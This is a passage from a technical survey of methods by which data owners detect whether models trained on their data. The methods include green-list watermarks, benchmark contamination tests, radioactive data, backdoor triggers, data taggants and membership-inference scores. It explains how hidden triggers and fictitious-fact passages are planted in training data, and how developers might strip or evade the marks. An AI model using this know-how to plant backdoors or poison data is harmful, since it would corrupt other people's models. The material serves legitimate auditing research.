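LexiMark makes the test more powerful but doesn't help control the false positive rate. The software follows a fixed rule, so there is no random key to compare with others that could have been drawn. The owner therefore still needs matched non-members, as in a passive audit. Adding a random choice would fix this. The software could find two equally rare synonyms for each word, and the owner could publish one at random.

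### Cost to the text and to the owner

Rastogi and colleagues asked 40 researchers to judge reworded versions of their own abstracts. Four preferred the new version and 24 found it acceptable, but 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major ones. A newspaper would have to check every article, since a paraphrase can add facts. In one example, Shetty and colleagues paraphrased a Wikipedia article about a rugby player who captained a hockey club in its first season, and the paraphrase added that he led the club "to success". Their software also sometimes turned conversations between several people on Hacker News, a discussion site, into summaries.

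Synonyms can also shift the meaning. In an example from German and colleagues, a loose substitution changes a board that "discussed" the risks of a merger into one that "argued" about them. With their usual settings, 88.6% of the book excerpts stayed close in meaning to the original by an automatic measure. A stricter rule raised this share to 99.9% but lowered the AUC from 0.959 to 0.887.

The amounts of text in this table come from models of very different sizes, some of them fine-tuned, so they are only a rough guide:

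| Mark | Change to the text | Marked text needed | Access to the model | Bound on false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | None that readers see, if hidden | About 90 documents sharing one string | Token probabilities | Exact |
| Look-alike letters | Invisible to readers, but disrupts search and tokens | Strength similar to a 20-character string in 256 documents | Token probabilities | Exact |
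| Copyright trap | 100 tokens, repeated | About 1,000 copies, for weak detection | Token probabilities | Exact only if the owner draws the trap at random and keeps the alternatives |
| STAMP | Full rewording | About 600 short questions | Token probabilities | Approximate, or exact with a separate draw for each document |
| SPECTRA | Full rewording | 100 to 150 passages | Probability of every possible token | None for the published test |
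| LexiMark | Up to five words per sentence | As few as 6 passages after fine-tuning, plus matched non-members | Probability of every possible token | Depends on the non-members |

Checking for any of the six marks requires the model's probabilities for a text that the owner submits, but a chatbot typically returns only the text it writes. An owner who suspects that a chatbot was trained on their data would have to get the probabilities from the developer or use a mark that shows up in the model's own writing.

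## Watermark tests that need no membership score

A data owner can publish text with a hidden pattern in its wording, then check whether a model's own predictions follow that pattern. This test doesn't use a membership score, which measures how well the model predicts the owner's text. The owner can calculate how often a model not trained on the text would follow the pattern by chance, so the test also needs no held-out texts or reference models.

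### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and co-authors designed the best-known pattern in 2023 so that AI companies could recognise text their models had written. The software that writes or rewords the text does the following for every token:

1. It combines the preceding tokens, usually two, with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. It uses the seed to pick a fixed share of the vocabulary, often half, as the "green list".
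3. It multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ, where δ is the strength of the mark, and then chooses a token.

If the software would otherwise choose a green token half the time, a δ of 2 raises that to 88%, and a δ of 4 raises it to 98%. But if one token outside the green list has 99% of the probability, a δ of 2 raises the chance of a green token only from 1% to 7%. The watermark is therefore strongest where many wordings are possible, and weak in code or mathematics.

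*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question reworded as "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" In this version, 73% of the tokens are green, compared with 47% in a rewording without the watermark. A reader without the key cannot tell which tokens are green, and each new pair of tokens gets a new green list, so the watermark has no fixed set of favoured words that a reader could notice.

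### Counting a model's predictions

Training on marked text makes a model more likely to predict the tokens in it, most of which are green. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that the owner can measure this lean with a procedure they call "reading mode":

1. The owner feeds the marked text through the suspect model and records the model's most likely next token at each position.
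2. For each position, the owner uses the key to recompute the green list.
3. The owner counts how many of the model's predictions are green.

If the model never trained on text marked with this key, each prediction has a probability γ of being green, where γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. If s of N predictions are green, the p-value is:

- p = Σ C(N, i) × γ^i × (1 − γ)^(N − i), summed over i from s to N

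Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. In one of the 2025 experiments, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, where chance would give 50%. An excess of three percentage points would be too small to notice in a single paragraph. Over this many predictions, however, the standard deviation is only 0.23 percentage points, so the result was 13 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

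The watermark's list of favored tokens after one pair of tokens is unrelated to its list after another, so a model can only have learned to favor the listed tokens after pairs that appeared in its training data. The owner therefore feeds in the marked text itself, or similar text marked with the same key, instead of simply asking the model to write something.

The formula also assumes that the predictions are independent. If the model predicts the same token after the same pair 50 times, it has made one lucky or unlucky guess, not 50, so the owner counts each combination of pair and token once. Marked text in the prompt can distort the test too, because a model that copies a phrase from its prompt copies the green tokens in it, whether or not it trained on them. The 2024 paper therefore skips any pair that the model has already read. When the researchers scored generated answers without these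 rules, models that had never trained on marked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With the rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of a valid test.

### Text from a watermarked chatbot

The 2024 experiments imitate a company that suspects a rival of training on its chatbot's answers. The researchers used the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 to write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the first LLaMA model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. They varied whether the company still had the texts the rival used, and whether it could run reading mode or could only read the rival's answers:

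| Access to the rival's model | Company has the texts used | Company has only other texts with the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mode | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Generated answers only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

In the right-hand column, the company detects the use of its key without knowing which answers the rival collected. Membership scores cannot do this, because they can only test a text that the owner can supply. A positive result shows that the rival trained on some text marked with the key, but not which text. When the company has the exact texts and the model's probabilities, the mark adds little, because ordinary membership scores also give p-values near 10⁻³⁰.

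The bottom row is closest to the situation of an owner testing a commercial chatbot. That test took about 10,000 queries and 1.5 million generated tokens, of which 600,000 were usable. The prompts also have to resemble the data the rival used. When the researchers trained a model on marked English text, English prompts gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, but prompts in one other language gave a p-value of about 0.01.

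### Contaminated benchmarks

A dataset owner who did not generate the text with a language model can have one reword it. The 2025 paper does this for benchmarks, so that their authors can tell whether a model trained on the test questions. The researchers reworded three benchmarks with a δ of 4, using a different key for each, and trained models with 1 billion weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens. During training they inserted all the questions 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. The table gives the p-value of the green-list test and, in brackets, the gain in the model's score on the benchmark in percentage points:

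| Insertions | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test became significant at about the point where training on the questions began to distort the scores, which is the effect a benchmark's author cares about. ARC-Challenge gave the weakest results because it had the least text, 64,000 tokens compared with 325,000 for MMLU. With the same number of insertions, smaller models gained less in score and had higher p-values, but models with equal score gains had similar p-values.

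The paper describes its p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark. This is the usual misreading of a p-value, because that probability also depends on how common such training is.

Rastogi and colleagues, however, found that the green-list test with a δ of 2 failed to detect questions that appeared four times in a corpus of 2 billion tokens. Their own method, STAMP, gave very low p-values on the same task. The weaker mark is probably part of the reason. STAMP also uses the probability of every token in the text, whereas a green-list count records only whether the top prediction is on the list. The green-list test also has less evidence to use if the suspect model's tokeniser differs from the one used for marking, because the owner can then score only tokens that both vocabularies contain.

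### Ranking the true key

Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubted the formula's p-values. In their early experiments, particular combinations of model, text and key broke the independence assumption even after they had removed repeats. They replaced the formula with a random-key test:

1. The owner draws the secret key at random from a large set before marking the data.
2. In an audit, the owner counts the green predictions under the true key.
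3. The owner draws M − 1 other keys and counts the same predictions again under each one's lists.
4. If the true key has the r-th highest count, the p-value is r/M.

The model's predictions don't depend on the key, so the owner queries the model only once per position. The researchers used a million keys. If 12 other keys scored higher than the true one, its p-value would be 13 in a million. This method can't give a p-value below one in a million, so the researchers estimated smaller ones by fitting a bell curve to the other keys' counts.

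The p-value comes from the rank lemma, with keys in place of versions. The true key still differs from the others because the owner wrote the text with it. A model that copies a phrase from its recent context produces extra green tokens under the true key alone, so the owner still has to remove repeats. An owner could avoid the problem by rewording the data once with each of 100 keys, publishing one version at random, and scoring each version under its own key, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 0.01.

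Across many keys, the p-values for models without marked training data were close to uniform, as they should be. But one of the two keys in the 10-billion-token experiments gave consistently high scores on models that had never trained on text marked with it. The test limits the false positive rate only on average across randomly drawn keys, not for each key, so an owner who draws such a key will tend to accuse innocent developers repeatedly. The bias appeared in models whose training started from a saved copy of an already trained model, and hardly at all in models trained from scratch.

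Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners test keys on representative models and data, and keep one that gives unremarkable scores. A dishonest owner could instead keep the key that scores highest on some public model. If the owner tried 1,000 keys, that key would have a p-value of about 0.001 on that model, and probably a low one on similar models too. As with marked photographs, a public lottery could choose the key rather than the owner.

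### Against loss, Min-K%, RMIA and LiRA

The same researchers compared the green-list test with membership scores on Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion weights. They used 1,500 documents about invented events, which a model could not have learned about elsewhere. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, each with its own key, and fine-tuned copies of the model on 131 million tokens in which the documents appeared about 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The text marked with any one key made up 0.05% to 6.3% of the training data. For comparison, they trained twin models on the documents' original wording.

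With 16 groups, each key covered about 94 documents. The AUCs for deciding whether a model had trained on a group were:

| Times the documents appeared | Green list, documents tested separately | Green list, text joined as in training | Loss | Min-K% | RMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
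| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When each document appeared once, the green-list test was hardly better than guessing, while the plain loss was nearly perfect because it was pooled over 94 documents. On single documents, the loss had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.93 for RMIA and 0.95 for LiRA, both of which used reference models that closely matched the target.

These AUCs favour the membership scores because computing an AUC requires no threshold. An owner testing a single suspect model needs a threshold, which the green-list test provides. Zhang and colleagues argue that the owner cannot reliably set one for membership scores on ordinary published data.

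The two green-list columns differ because of how developers prepare text. Training software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into chunks, here of 4,096 tokens, so the model learns each document after whatever text precedes it. An owner who doesn't know the order has to test each document by itself. The green lists are the same either way, but the model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so it shows less of its learned preference for green tokens when a document is tested alone. The second column is the best case, which requires the developer's exact chunks.

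### Ten billion tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then diluted the marked text much further. They trained models on 10.5 billion tokens, of which each key's 750 documents made up 0.005% if they appeared once and about 0.08% if they appeared 16 times. Some runs continued training Qwen3-1.7B and others started from scratch with the same architecture. These are typical p-values for documents tested separately, averaged over the two keys on a logarithmic scale:

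| Times the marked text appeared | Continued training | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.0002 to 0.007 | below 10⁻⁶ |

The test detected nothing after a single appearance. The low p-values for continued training are also less impressive than they look, because the warm key raised the counts of the unmarked twins as well. The strong results of the 2025 benchmark experiments came from models trained from scratch, and would probably have been weaker if a developer had added the questions to an existing model. Joining the text as in training lowered the estimated p-value from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴⁵ for models trained from scratch with eight evenly spread appearances.

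The loss separated nearly all the trained models from the untrained ones, even after a single appearance. But each setting had only two trained and two untrained models, so the AUC could take only five values.

### What each test assumes

Neither test is better for every owner, because they depend on different things:

| The owner must have | Green-list test | Loss, Min-K% | RMIA, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
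| Control of the data before release | Yes | No | No |
| Output from the model | Most likely next token at each position | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Matched non-members to set a threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference models | No | No | Yes |
| A tokeniser that largely matches the model's | Yes | No | No |

The green-list test is harder to run on a commercial service than the second row suggests. To get the model's next token at every position in a 1,000-token article, an owner without special access would have to send 1,000 queries, each containing the article up to that position, or about 500,000 tokens in all. A chatbot might also reply to the text instead of continuing it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues themselves question whether reading mode is practical on today's leading services.

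Invented facts avoid this difficulty. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about a made-up entity and its attributes to a dataset. The passages read like ordinary prose, so a filter for odd strings should miss them. Models memorise them better when the passages are more numerous, longer, and more varied in the attributes they mention. The dataset's owner can then test a chatbot by asking it about the entity. If the owner had drawn each of five attributes at random from ten options, a model that had never seen the passages would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five right. This watermark suits a novelist or a database publisher better than a newspaper, which cannot print false information.

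A developer who could recognise marked text could delete it. Some watermarks hardly change the statistics of the writing, which makes them very hard to recognise but may also make them harder for a model to learn. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a model could learn from examples to write watermarked text by itself, but needed many more examples when the watermark distorted the text less. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether a watermark can be both easy to learn and impossible to recognise.

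### Three kinds of mark for images

A dataset owner has more choices with image classifiers, and can look for the signature in the model's weights or in its outputs on specially made pictures.

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a watermark that can be detected in a model's weights. A classifier turns each image into a list of d numbers, its features, and has a set of d weights for each class. For each class, the owner picks a random secret direction in feature space and slightly changes the pixels of the images to be marked, so that their features shift in that direction. Training on these images tilts the class's weights the same way. The owner tests a model by measuring the cosine similarity between the weights and the secret direction, which is 1 if they are aligned and 0 if they are at right angles.

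If the developer did not use the marked images, the direction is random with respect to the weights, so the cosine similarity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 0.044. A similarity of 0.1 for one class would have a p-value of about 0.01, and an average of 0.01 over 1,000 classes would be seven standard deviations above zero. A new model's features don't line up with those of the network used for marking, so the owner first fits a linear map between the two on unmarked images. The researchers marked 1% of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and obtained p-values below 10⁻⁴. The classifier's accuracy changed by no more than 0.1%. Without access to the weights, the owner has to compare losses or train an imitation of the model from its answers, which takes many queries.

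Backdoor marks change the model's answers. In the method of *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022), the owner adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some of the images so that models trained on the dataset assign a chosen label to any image with the trigger. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it images with the trigger and checks whether the chosen label becomes more likely. The paper calls a mark harmless if accuracy on ordinary images hardly falls, but this definition doesn't cover what happens when someone else finds the trigger. *HoneyImage* (2025) argues that the induced errors can hurt people who use the dataset legitimately.

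The false positive rate of a backdoor test has no firm bound either. The usual test checks whether the trigger raises the label's probability by more than a chosen margin, and *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that nobody has proved that an innocent model stays within the margin. An innocent model can come close to exceeding it. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) trains a network to add faint marks to chest X-rays that make a classifier report a certain medical finding. Marking an X-ray shifted the finding's probability by 0.84 in a model trained on the marked dataset, but also by 0.26 in an independent one. With an earlier method, the shift in the independent model was 0.29 and the p-value was 0.058, so the test came close to accusing it. The independent models probably responded because the marks are adjusted until they fool an ordinary classifier that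 never trained on marked data, and such marks can fool other innocent classifiers too.

Data taggants, the method of Bouaziz and colleagues, also test whether a model gives secret answers, but they use no trigger. The owner generates pictures of random noise, called keys, and draws a random label for each. The owner then alters a few ordinary photographs, without changing their labels, so that training on them pushes the model in the same direction as training on the keys would. To test a model, the owner shows it the keys and counts how often the secret label is among its ten most likely. With 1,000 classes, a model that was not trained on the altered photographs has a 1% chance of including each key's label in its top ten, even if it gives every noise picture the same ten labels. Three matches out of ten keys would have a p-value of about 0.0001.

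With 0.1% of ImageNet altered and the developer using the owner's training recipe, 87.5% of the keys matched on average, and accuracy stayed at 64.2%. Nine matches out of ten give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷. The paper reports 10⁻⁶⁰ by combining four training runs as if they were independent, although all four used the same keys. With 0.01% of the images altered, 5% of the keys matched and the result was not significant. Only about 10% of the keys matched when the owner designed the mark on one model family and the developer trained the other.

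The exact bound also depends on the labels staying random. The researchers drew 20 keys and kept the ten that worked best with their marking procedure. If that choice favoured labels that classifiers tend to give to noise, models not trained on the data would match more than 1% of the time. An owner can avoid this problem by testing every key drawn.

| Mark | What the owner needs from the model | Harm to the model | Bound on false accusations |
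|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Weights | Accuracy changed by at most 0.1% | Exact, from the random directions |
| Backdoor | Labels or probabilities for triggered images | Anyone who finds the trigger can cause errors | None, because it depends on the chosen margin |
| Data taggants | Ten most likely labels for noise pictures | Little or no loss of accuracy, and odd answers only on noise | Exact if the key labels stay random |

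Marks can also affect the privacy of people in the data. LexiMark's rarer synonyms made single book excerpts much easier to identify as training data, which would help an owner prove that a model was trained on a book. Before marking its records, a hospital should check whether the mark would also help an outsider find out which patients were in the training data.

### Certified marks and a probabilistic one

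A developer who expects an audit can interfere with it by adding noise to every picture that users submit. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *CertDW* that backdoor tests degrade sharply under such noise, even when it is accidental. In their method, the owner adds random noise many times to each triggered image and measures how reliably the suspect model still gives the chosen label. The owner also measures how reliably innocent models label ordinary images under the same noise. If the suspect's figure is higher than nearly all of theirs, the owner concludes that the developer used the dataset.

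Qiao and colleagues prove that a gap between the two figures survives any change to the test images within a certain size, which is why they call the mark "certified". The certificate doesn't by itself limit false accusations. To limit those, the owner relies on the innocent models being comparable to the suspect, and needs at least 99 of them for a false positive rate of 1%. Training that many is feasible for small classifiers but not for the largest models.

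In *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues proposed a different remedy called DIP. It is meant for people who sell data through a broker and suspect the broker of reselling it without paying them. DIP gives the marked images several labels in fixed proportions, such as 60% one label and 20% each of two others, because many defences against backdoors look for a pattern that always leads to the same label. The owner then checks whether the suspect model's answers show those labels in those proportions. Another version leaves the model's top label unchanged and shifts only its confidence, which reduces the harm to users. With 1% of the data marked, the mark took effect in 89.4% of cases on average across four image and five text datasets. It also withstood 13 kinds of interference, including joint attempts by a broker and developer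 to remove it. Matching a set of proportions by accident is less likely than matching one label, but an exact bound on false accusations would still require the owner to draw the labels at random, as with taggants.

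## Data that is partly used or altered

Most of the tests so far distinguish between a developer that trained on the owner's records as published and one that trained on none of them. In practice, a developer may scrape half of an archive, cut long articles short, or collect a copy that another site has edited. Owners who accuse a developer of training on their dataset then have to specify what counts as training on it.

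### What counts as training on the dataset

One workable rule is to count a developer as having trained on a dataset to the extent that the training data contained the dataset's own words or pixels, regardless of who supplied them.

Under this rule an excerpt counts, but only for the part the developer took. A developer who trained on the first three paragraphs of every article did use the archive, but an owner who tests the full articles will mix trained and untrained text and get a weaker result. Very small excerpts are harder to classify. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) argues that if a developer trained on a single record, "we can hardly say the dataset is used", but it would still be false to claim that the developer used none of it. The owner can avoid the dispute by claiming that the developer used some of the dataset and, if possible, estimating how much.

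Training on a third party's copy also counts as using the dataset, because the model learned from the same words. If the complaint is about a paywall or a broken licence, the owner also needs to know where the copy came from. An owner who marks data could give each licensee a different random version, put another on the public site, and check which version the model fits best.

Paraphrases are more contentious. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, call two texts equivalent if their measured similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold and swapping one for the other in the training data hardly changes how useful the fine-tuned model is. By this definition, training on a complete rewording counts as using the original. But two reporters at the same press conference could independently write equivalent articles, and a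 developer who trained on one would then count as having trained on both. The rule above includes a light edit that keeps long runs of the original but excludes a complete rewording. An owner whose text the developer reworded can instead claim that the developer trained on material derived from the dataset, which requires evidence of where the rewording came from.

Training on a translation or summary of a text doesn't count as training on the text either. A court might treat a translation as the owner's work, but a membership score on the original would be little evidence that the model was trained on the translation, because the two texts share almost no tokens. If summaries counted, training on Wikipedia would count as training on the Harry Potter novels, because Wikipedia summarizes their plots.

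The tests don't apply this rule exactly, because each one has its own null hypothesis:

| Test | Null hypothesis it can reject | Altered data that can also lead to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one record, with a threshold from unrelated non-members | The training data contained neither this record nor anything close to it | Edited copies, long excerpts |
| Disputed records against held-out records | The two groups are exchangeable | Excerpts and copies, or any other difference between the groups |
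| Randomly drawn marks | The model does not depend on the owner's draw | Excerpts and copies that keep the mark |
| Green-list watermark | The model does not depend on the secret key | Any text that carries the same watermark |

Training on a translation or summary of a work will rarely lead to rejection of the null hypothesis in any row, unless the work is so famous that other people's writing about it raises its score. None of the rows is a test of whether the developer got the data from the owner.

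### Using part of the data

If a developer uses only some of an owner's marked photographs, the coin-flip audit keeps its false positive rate (FPR) but loses power. Let u be the share of the photographs that the developer used, and w the chance that the published version of a used photograph scores higher than its hidden twin. Pairs that the developer didn't use are still coin flips, so:

- Chance of winning a random pair = 0.5 + u × (w − 0.5)

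Suppose w is 0.7. An owner with 250 photographs, all of them used, can expect 175 wins, which is 6.3 standard deviations above the 125 expected by chance. If the developer used 250 of an owner's 5,000 photographs, the owner can expect 2,550 wins, which is 1.4 standard deviations above chance. Both owners expect 50 extra wins, but the unused pairs add noise. An owner who knows which part of a site the developer probably scraped should test that part alone and choose it before seeing any results.

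Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers on random subsets of the owner's published images, varying the share used. The audit detected use in all 20 runs when the developer had used at least 70% of the published CIFAR-10 images, or at least 40% of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet images. This held even when the classifier returned only labels and the owner did not know the correct labels. Twenty detections in 20 runs are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%.

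The test's threshold also limits how small a share of used images it can detect. With 5,000 pairs, the owner needs 2,638 wins. If the developer used 275 or fewer of the images, the expected number of wins would be below that threshold even if the published version won every used pair.

Huang and colleagues also compared their method with radioactive data, the mark that tilts a classifier's weights in a secret direction. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each method detected use:

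| Marked share of the training set | CIFAR-10, paired marks | CIFAR-10, radioactive data | CIFAR-100, paired marks | CIFAR-100, radioactive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2% | 11 | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 5% | 19 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

The comparison gave radioactive data an advantage, because its owner had the model's weights and knew the labels in advance, while the owner of the paired marks saw only the model's answers. The radioactive test averages over one secret direction per class, so it has only ten on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,000 on ImageNet, where the method had succeeded. A backdoor mark on 1% of CIFAR-100 was detected in 19 of 20 runs with one setting of its decision rule and in none with a slightly different setting.

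Passive tests of a whole dataset also weaken when the developer uses only part of it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* applies such a test to models retrained on random parts of four datasets. When the models had trained on 75% of the records, the test missed one model on each of two datasets. At 50%, it missed models on all four. The test counts evidence over the full dataset, so the unused records weaken the owner's evidence.

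An owner might prefer to estimate directly what share of the dataset was used. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) treats the disputed records as a mixture of members and non-members and estimates the proportions. Suppose that half of all non-members score below some value v, but only 30% of the disputed records do. Non-members can then make up at most 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%, of the dataset, even if every disputed record below v is a non-member, so the developer used at least 40% of it. The calculation needs the scores of non-members that resemble the disputed records. Łapacz and colleagues generate artificial records to serve as these non-members, and their estimates were reliable on large image generators. But artificial records can differ from real ones in ways that affect the score, as they did in the tests on language models,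 and this would bias the estimate.

### Marks for very small shares

A photographer's pictures are likely to be far less than 1% of a large training set. Zitao Chen and Karthik Pattabiraman stress-tested Huang and colleagues' software in *Anonymity Unveiled*. The software detected every use when 1% of CIFAR-100 was marked, but only 20% of uses when 0.1% was marked. When it had only the model's predicted labels, it detected 5%, no better than guessing.

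Part of this loss occurs because the sequential test is conservative. Even if the developer trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, 0.1% of them is only 50 pairs, and the owner needs to win 40 of those instead of the 32 that a single binomial test requires.

Chen and Pattabiraman designed a tool for such owners, MembershipTracker, which they presented at the CCS security conference in October 2025. It works in three steps:

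1. The owner draws a random pattern of 16 coloured stripes and blends it into every photograph, with 70% of the weight on the photograph and 30% on the stripes.
2. The owner adds a faint random texture, which makes the original content less useful to the classifier, so that the model relies more on memorising the stripes.
3. In an audit, the owner computes the model's average loss over all the marked photographs. The owner compares it with the average loss on many groups of other people's photographs, each group marked with different random stripes, and accuses the developer if their own average is lower than nearly all of the others.

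The marks can be stronger than those of Huang and colleagues because the tool doesn't have to compare two nearly identical versions of a photograph. All the owner's photographs also share one pattern, so the pattern appears many times in each pass over the data.

On CIFAR-100, with 25 photographs per owner in a training set of 25,000, the plain loss identified 1.28% of single unmarked photographs at an FPR of 1%. Blending in the stripes raised this to 16.44%, adding the texture raised it to 57.8%, and averaging over each owner's 25 photographs raised it to 100%. Much of the improvement comes from averaging. With 15 unmarked photographs per owner, a threshold loose enough to catch every collection used in training flagged only 0.34% of unused collections. The marks matter most for the smallest collections. With five photographs per owner, they cut the share of unused collections flagged from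 7.18% to 0.64%.

The tool also worked on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million images, with 1,000 owners auditing the same model. Owners with 125 or 63 photographs each detected every use with no false accusations. With 32 photographs each, or 0.0025% of the training set, they detected more than 75% of uses at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Partial use weakens this test too, because unused photographs raise the average loss. When the developer trained on 70% of each owner's 50 photographs, the test still caught every owner with no false positives. Catching every owner meant an FPR of 0.34% when the developer used 50% of the photographs, and 2.42% at 30%. Chen and Pattabiraman argue that developers have a reason not to discard photographs, since using only half reduced the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. That drop is far too large to come from the few audited owners, so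 it presumably reflects discarding half of everyone's images. A developer who discarded half of only one photographer's pictures would lose almost no accuracy.

The tool's FPR is only measured, whereas the bound from coin flips is proven. Because the owner draws the stripes at random, they could get a proven FPR of 1% by marking the same photographs with 999 other random patterns and checking whether the published pattern has one of the ten lowest average losses. The stripes are visible on close inspection, which some photographers will not accept. A developer can also try to remove marks, but most of the measures that worked in these image experiments made the model noticeably less accurate.

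### Ordinary processing

Developers usually process data before training on it, whether or not they expect an audit. They remove duplicates, cut long documents, mix sources and sometimes reword text.

Deduplication should hurt owners whose work many sites have reposted, because repeated exposure strengthened the trace in the OLMo 2 experiment. But Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found that a few extra copies don't help an auditor who has only the loss. Nik Khah took sentences from the middle of six famous novels and looked up how often each one appeared in OLMo 2's published training data. The loss under a 1-billion-weight model separated them from absent sentences with these AUCs:

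| Exact copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| About 1,200 (twelve famous lines) | 0.83 |

The differences among the first three figures could be due to chance. The two experiments don't conflict, because their conditions differed. The OLMo 2 test had a near-perfect reference model and used long papers, all inserted within one stage of 50 billion tokens. Nik Khah's sentences had 10 to 16 words, and their copies were scattered through trillions of tokens.

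Filters also miss many copies. Nik Khah notes that a count of exact matches doesn't include a sentence reprinted with a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place. In a test on 10 million tokens of web text, Cui and colleagues found that a single pass of an exact-match filter removed few data watermarks. Language models memorise slightly altered copies of a passage almost as well as identical ones, according to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, so most of the memorisation remains if a filter misses the altered copies.

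*AttenMIA* (2026) describes an attack that uses a language model's attention signals. It reports that, in most cases, the attack's success differed negligibly between Pythia models trained on the original Pile and those trained on a deduplicated version. This is weak evidence that deduplication leaves the trace of training intact, because part of the attack's success may have come from differences between members and non-members that are unrelated to training, and deduplication wouldn't have affected those.

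Truncating a document before training removes evidence in proportion to the text cut. If training raises the probability of every token by a similar amount and the noise is independent between tokens, cutting a 5,000-token article to 512 tokens reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to about a third. A data owner who doesn't know about the cut weakens the test further by running it on the whole article, because the model never saw about nine-tenths of the text.

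Mixing in more text has a larger measured effect. Shetty and colleagues trained their Pythia model on three collections of 500 short documents, together with either 500 million or 5 billion tokens of other text. The AUC of Min-K%++ on single documents fell as follows:

| Collection | With 500 million other tokens | With 5 billion other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Hacker News | 0.84 | 0.55 |
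| PubMed | 0.72 | 0.51 |

A mark is easier to detect after being diluted with other text if the test combines evidence from the whole dataset. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang mark a text by making randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. They could still detect the mark when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

Rewording documents before training removes most of the signal that membership tests detect on the originals. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights for three passes, once on original documents and once on versions reworded by other language models, then ran nine membership tests on the originals. The tests found signals after training on the originals but performed much worse after training on the reworded versions, although the two resulting models were about equally useful. A data owner therefore can't treat a negative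 result as evidence that the developer didn't use a reworded copy.

### Non-members that resemble members

Altered copies can also cause false accusations. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor shows a judge photographs that a test has flagged, along with evidence that the test rarely flags non-members. The developer responds with similar new photographs that the model cannot have trained on. If the test flags many of those too, the judge has reason to dismiss the case.

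Rezaei and Liu tried this with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, taking the lookalikes from a larger public collection with the same classes. In one experiment, LiRA had an FPR of 0.034% on ordinary non-members and about 1.1% on the lookalikes, roughly 32 times as high. The FPR of another attack that uses reference models rose from 0.003% to about 5.5%, more than 1,800 times as high. These are close to worst cases, because the lookalikes were chosen to resemble the photographs with the highest scores. The attacks still correctly classified most of the lookalikes as non-members. Rezaei and Liu compare the problem to firearm matching, where examiners' FPR rose from 0.02% to 1.5% once studies stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the candidates.

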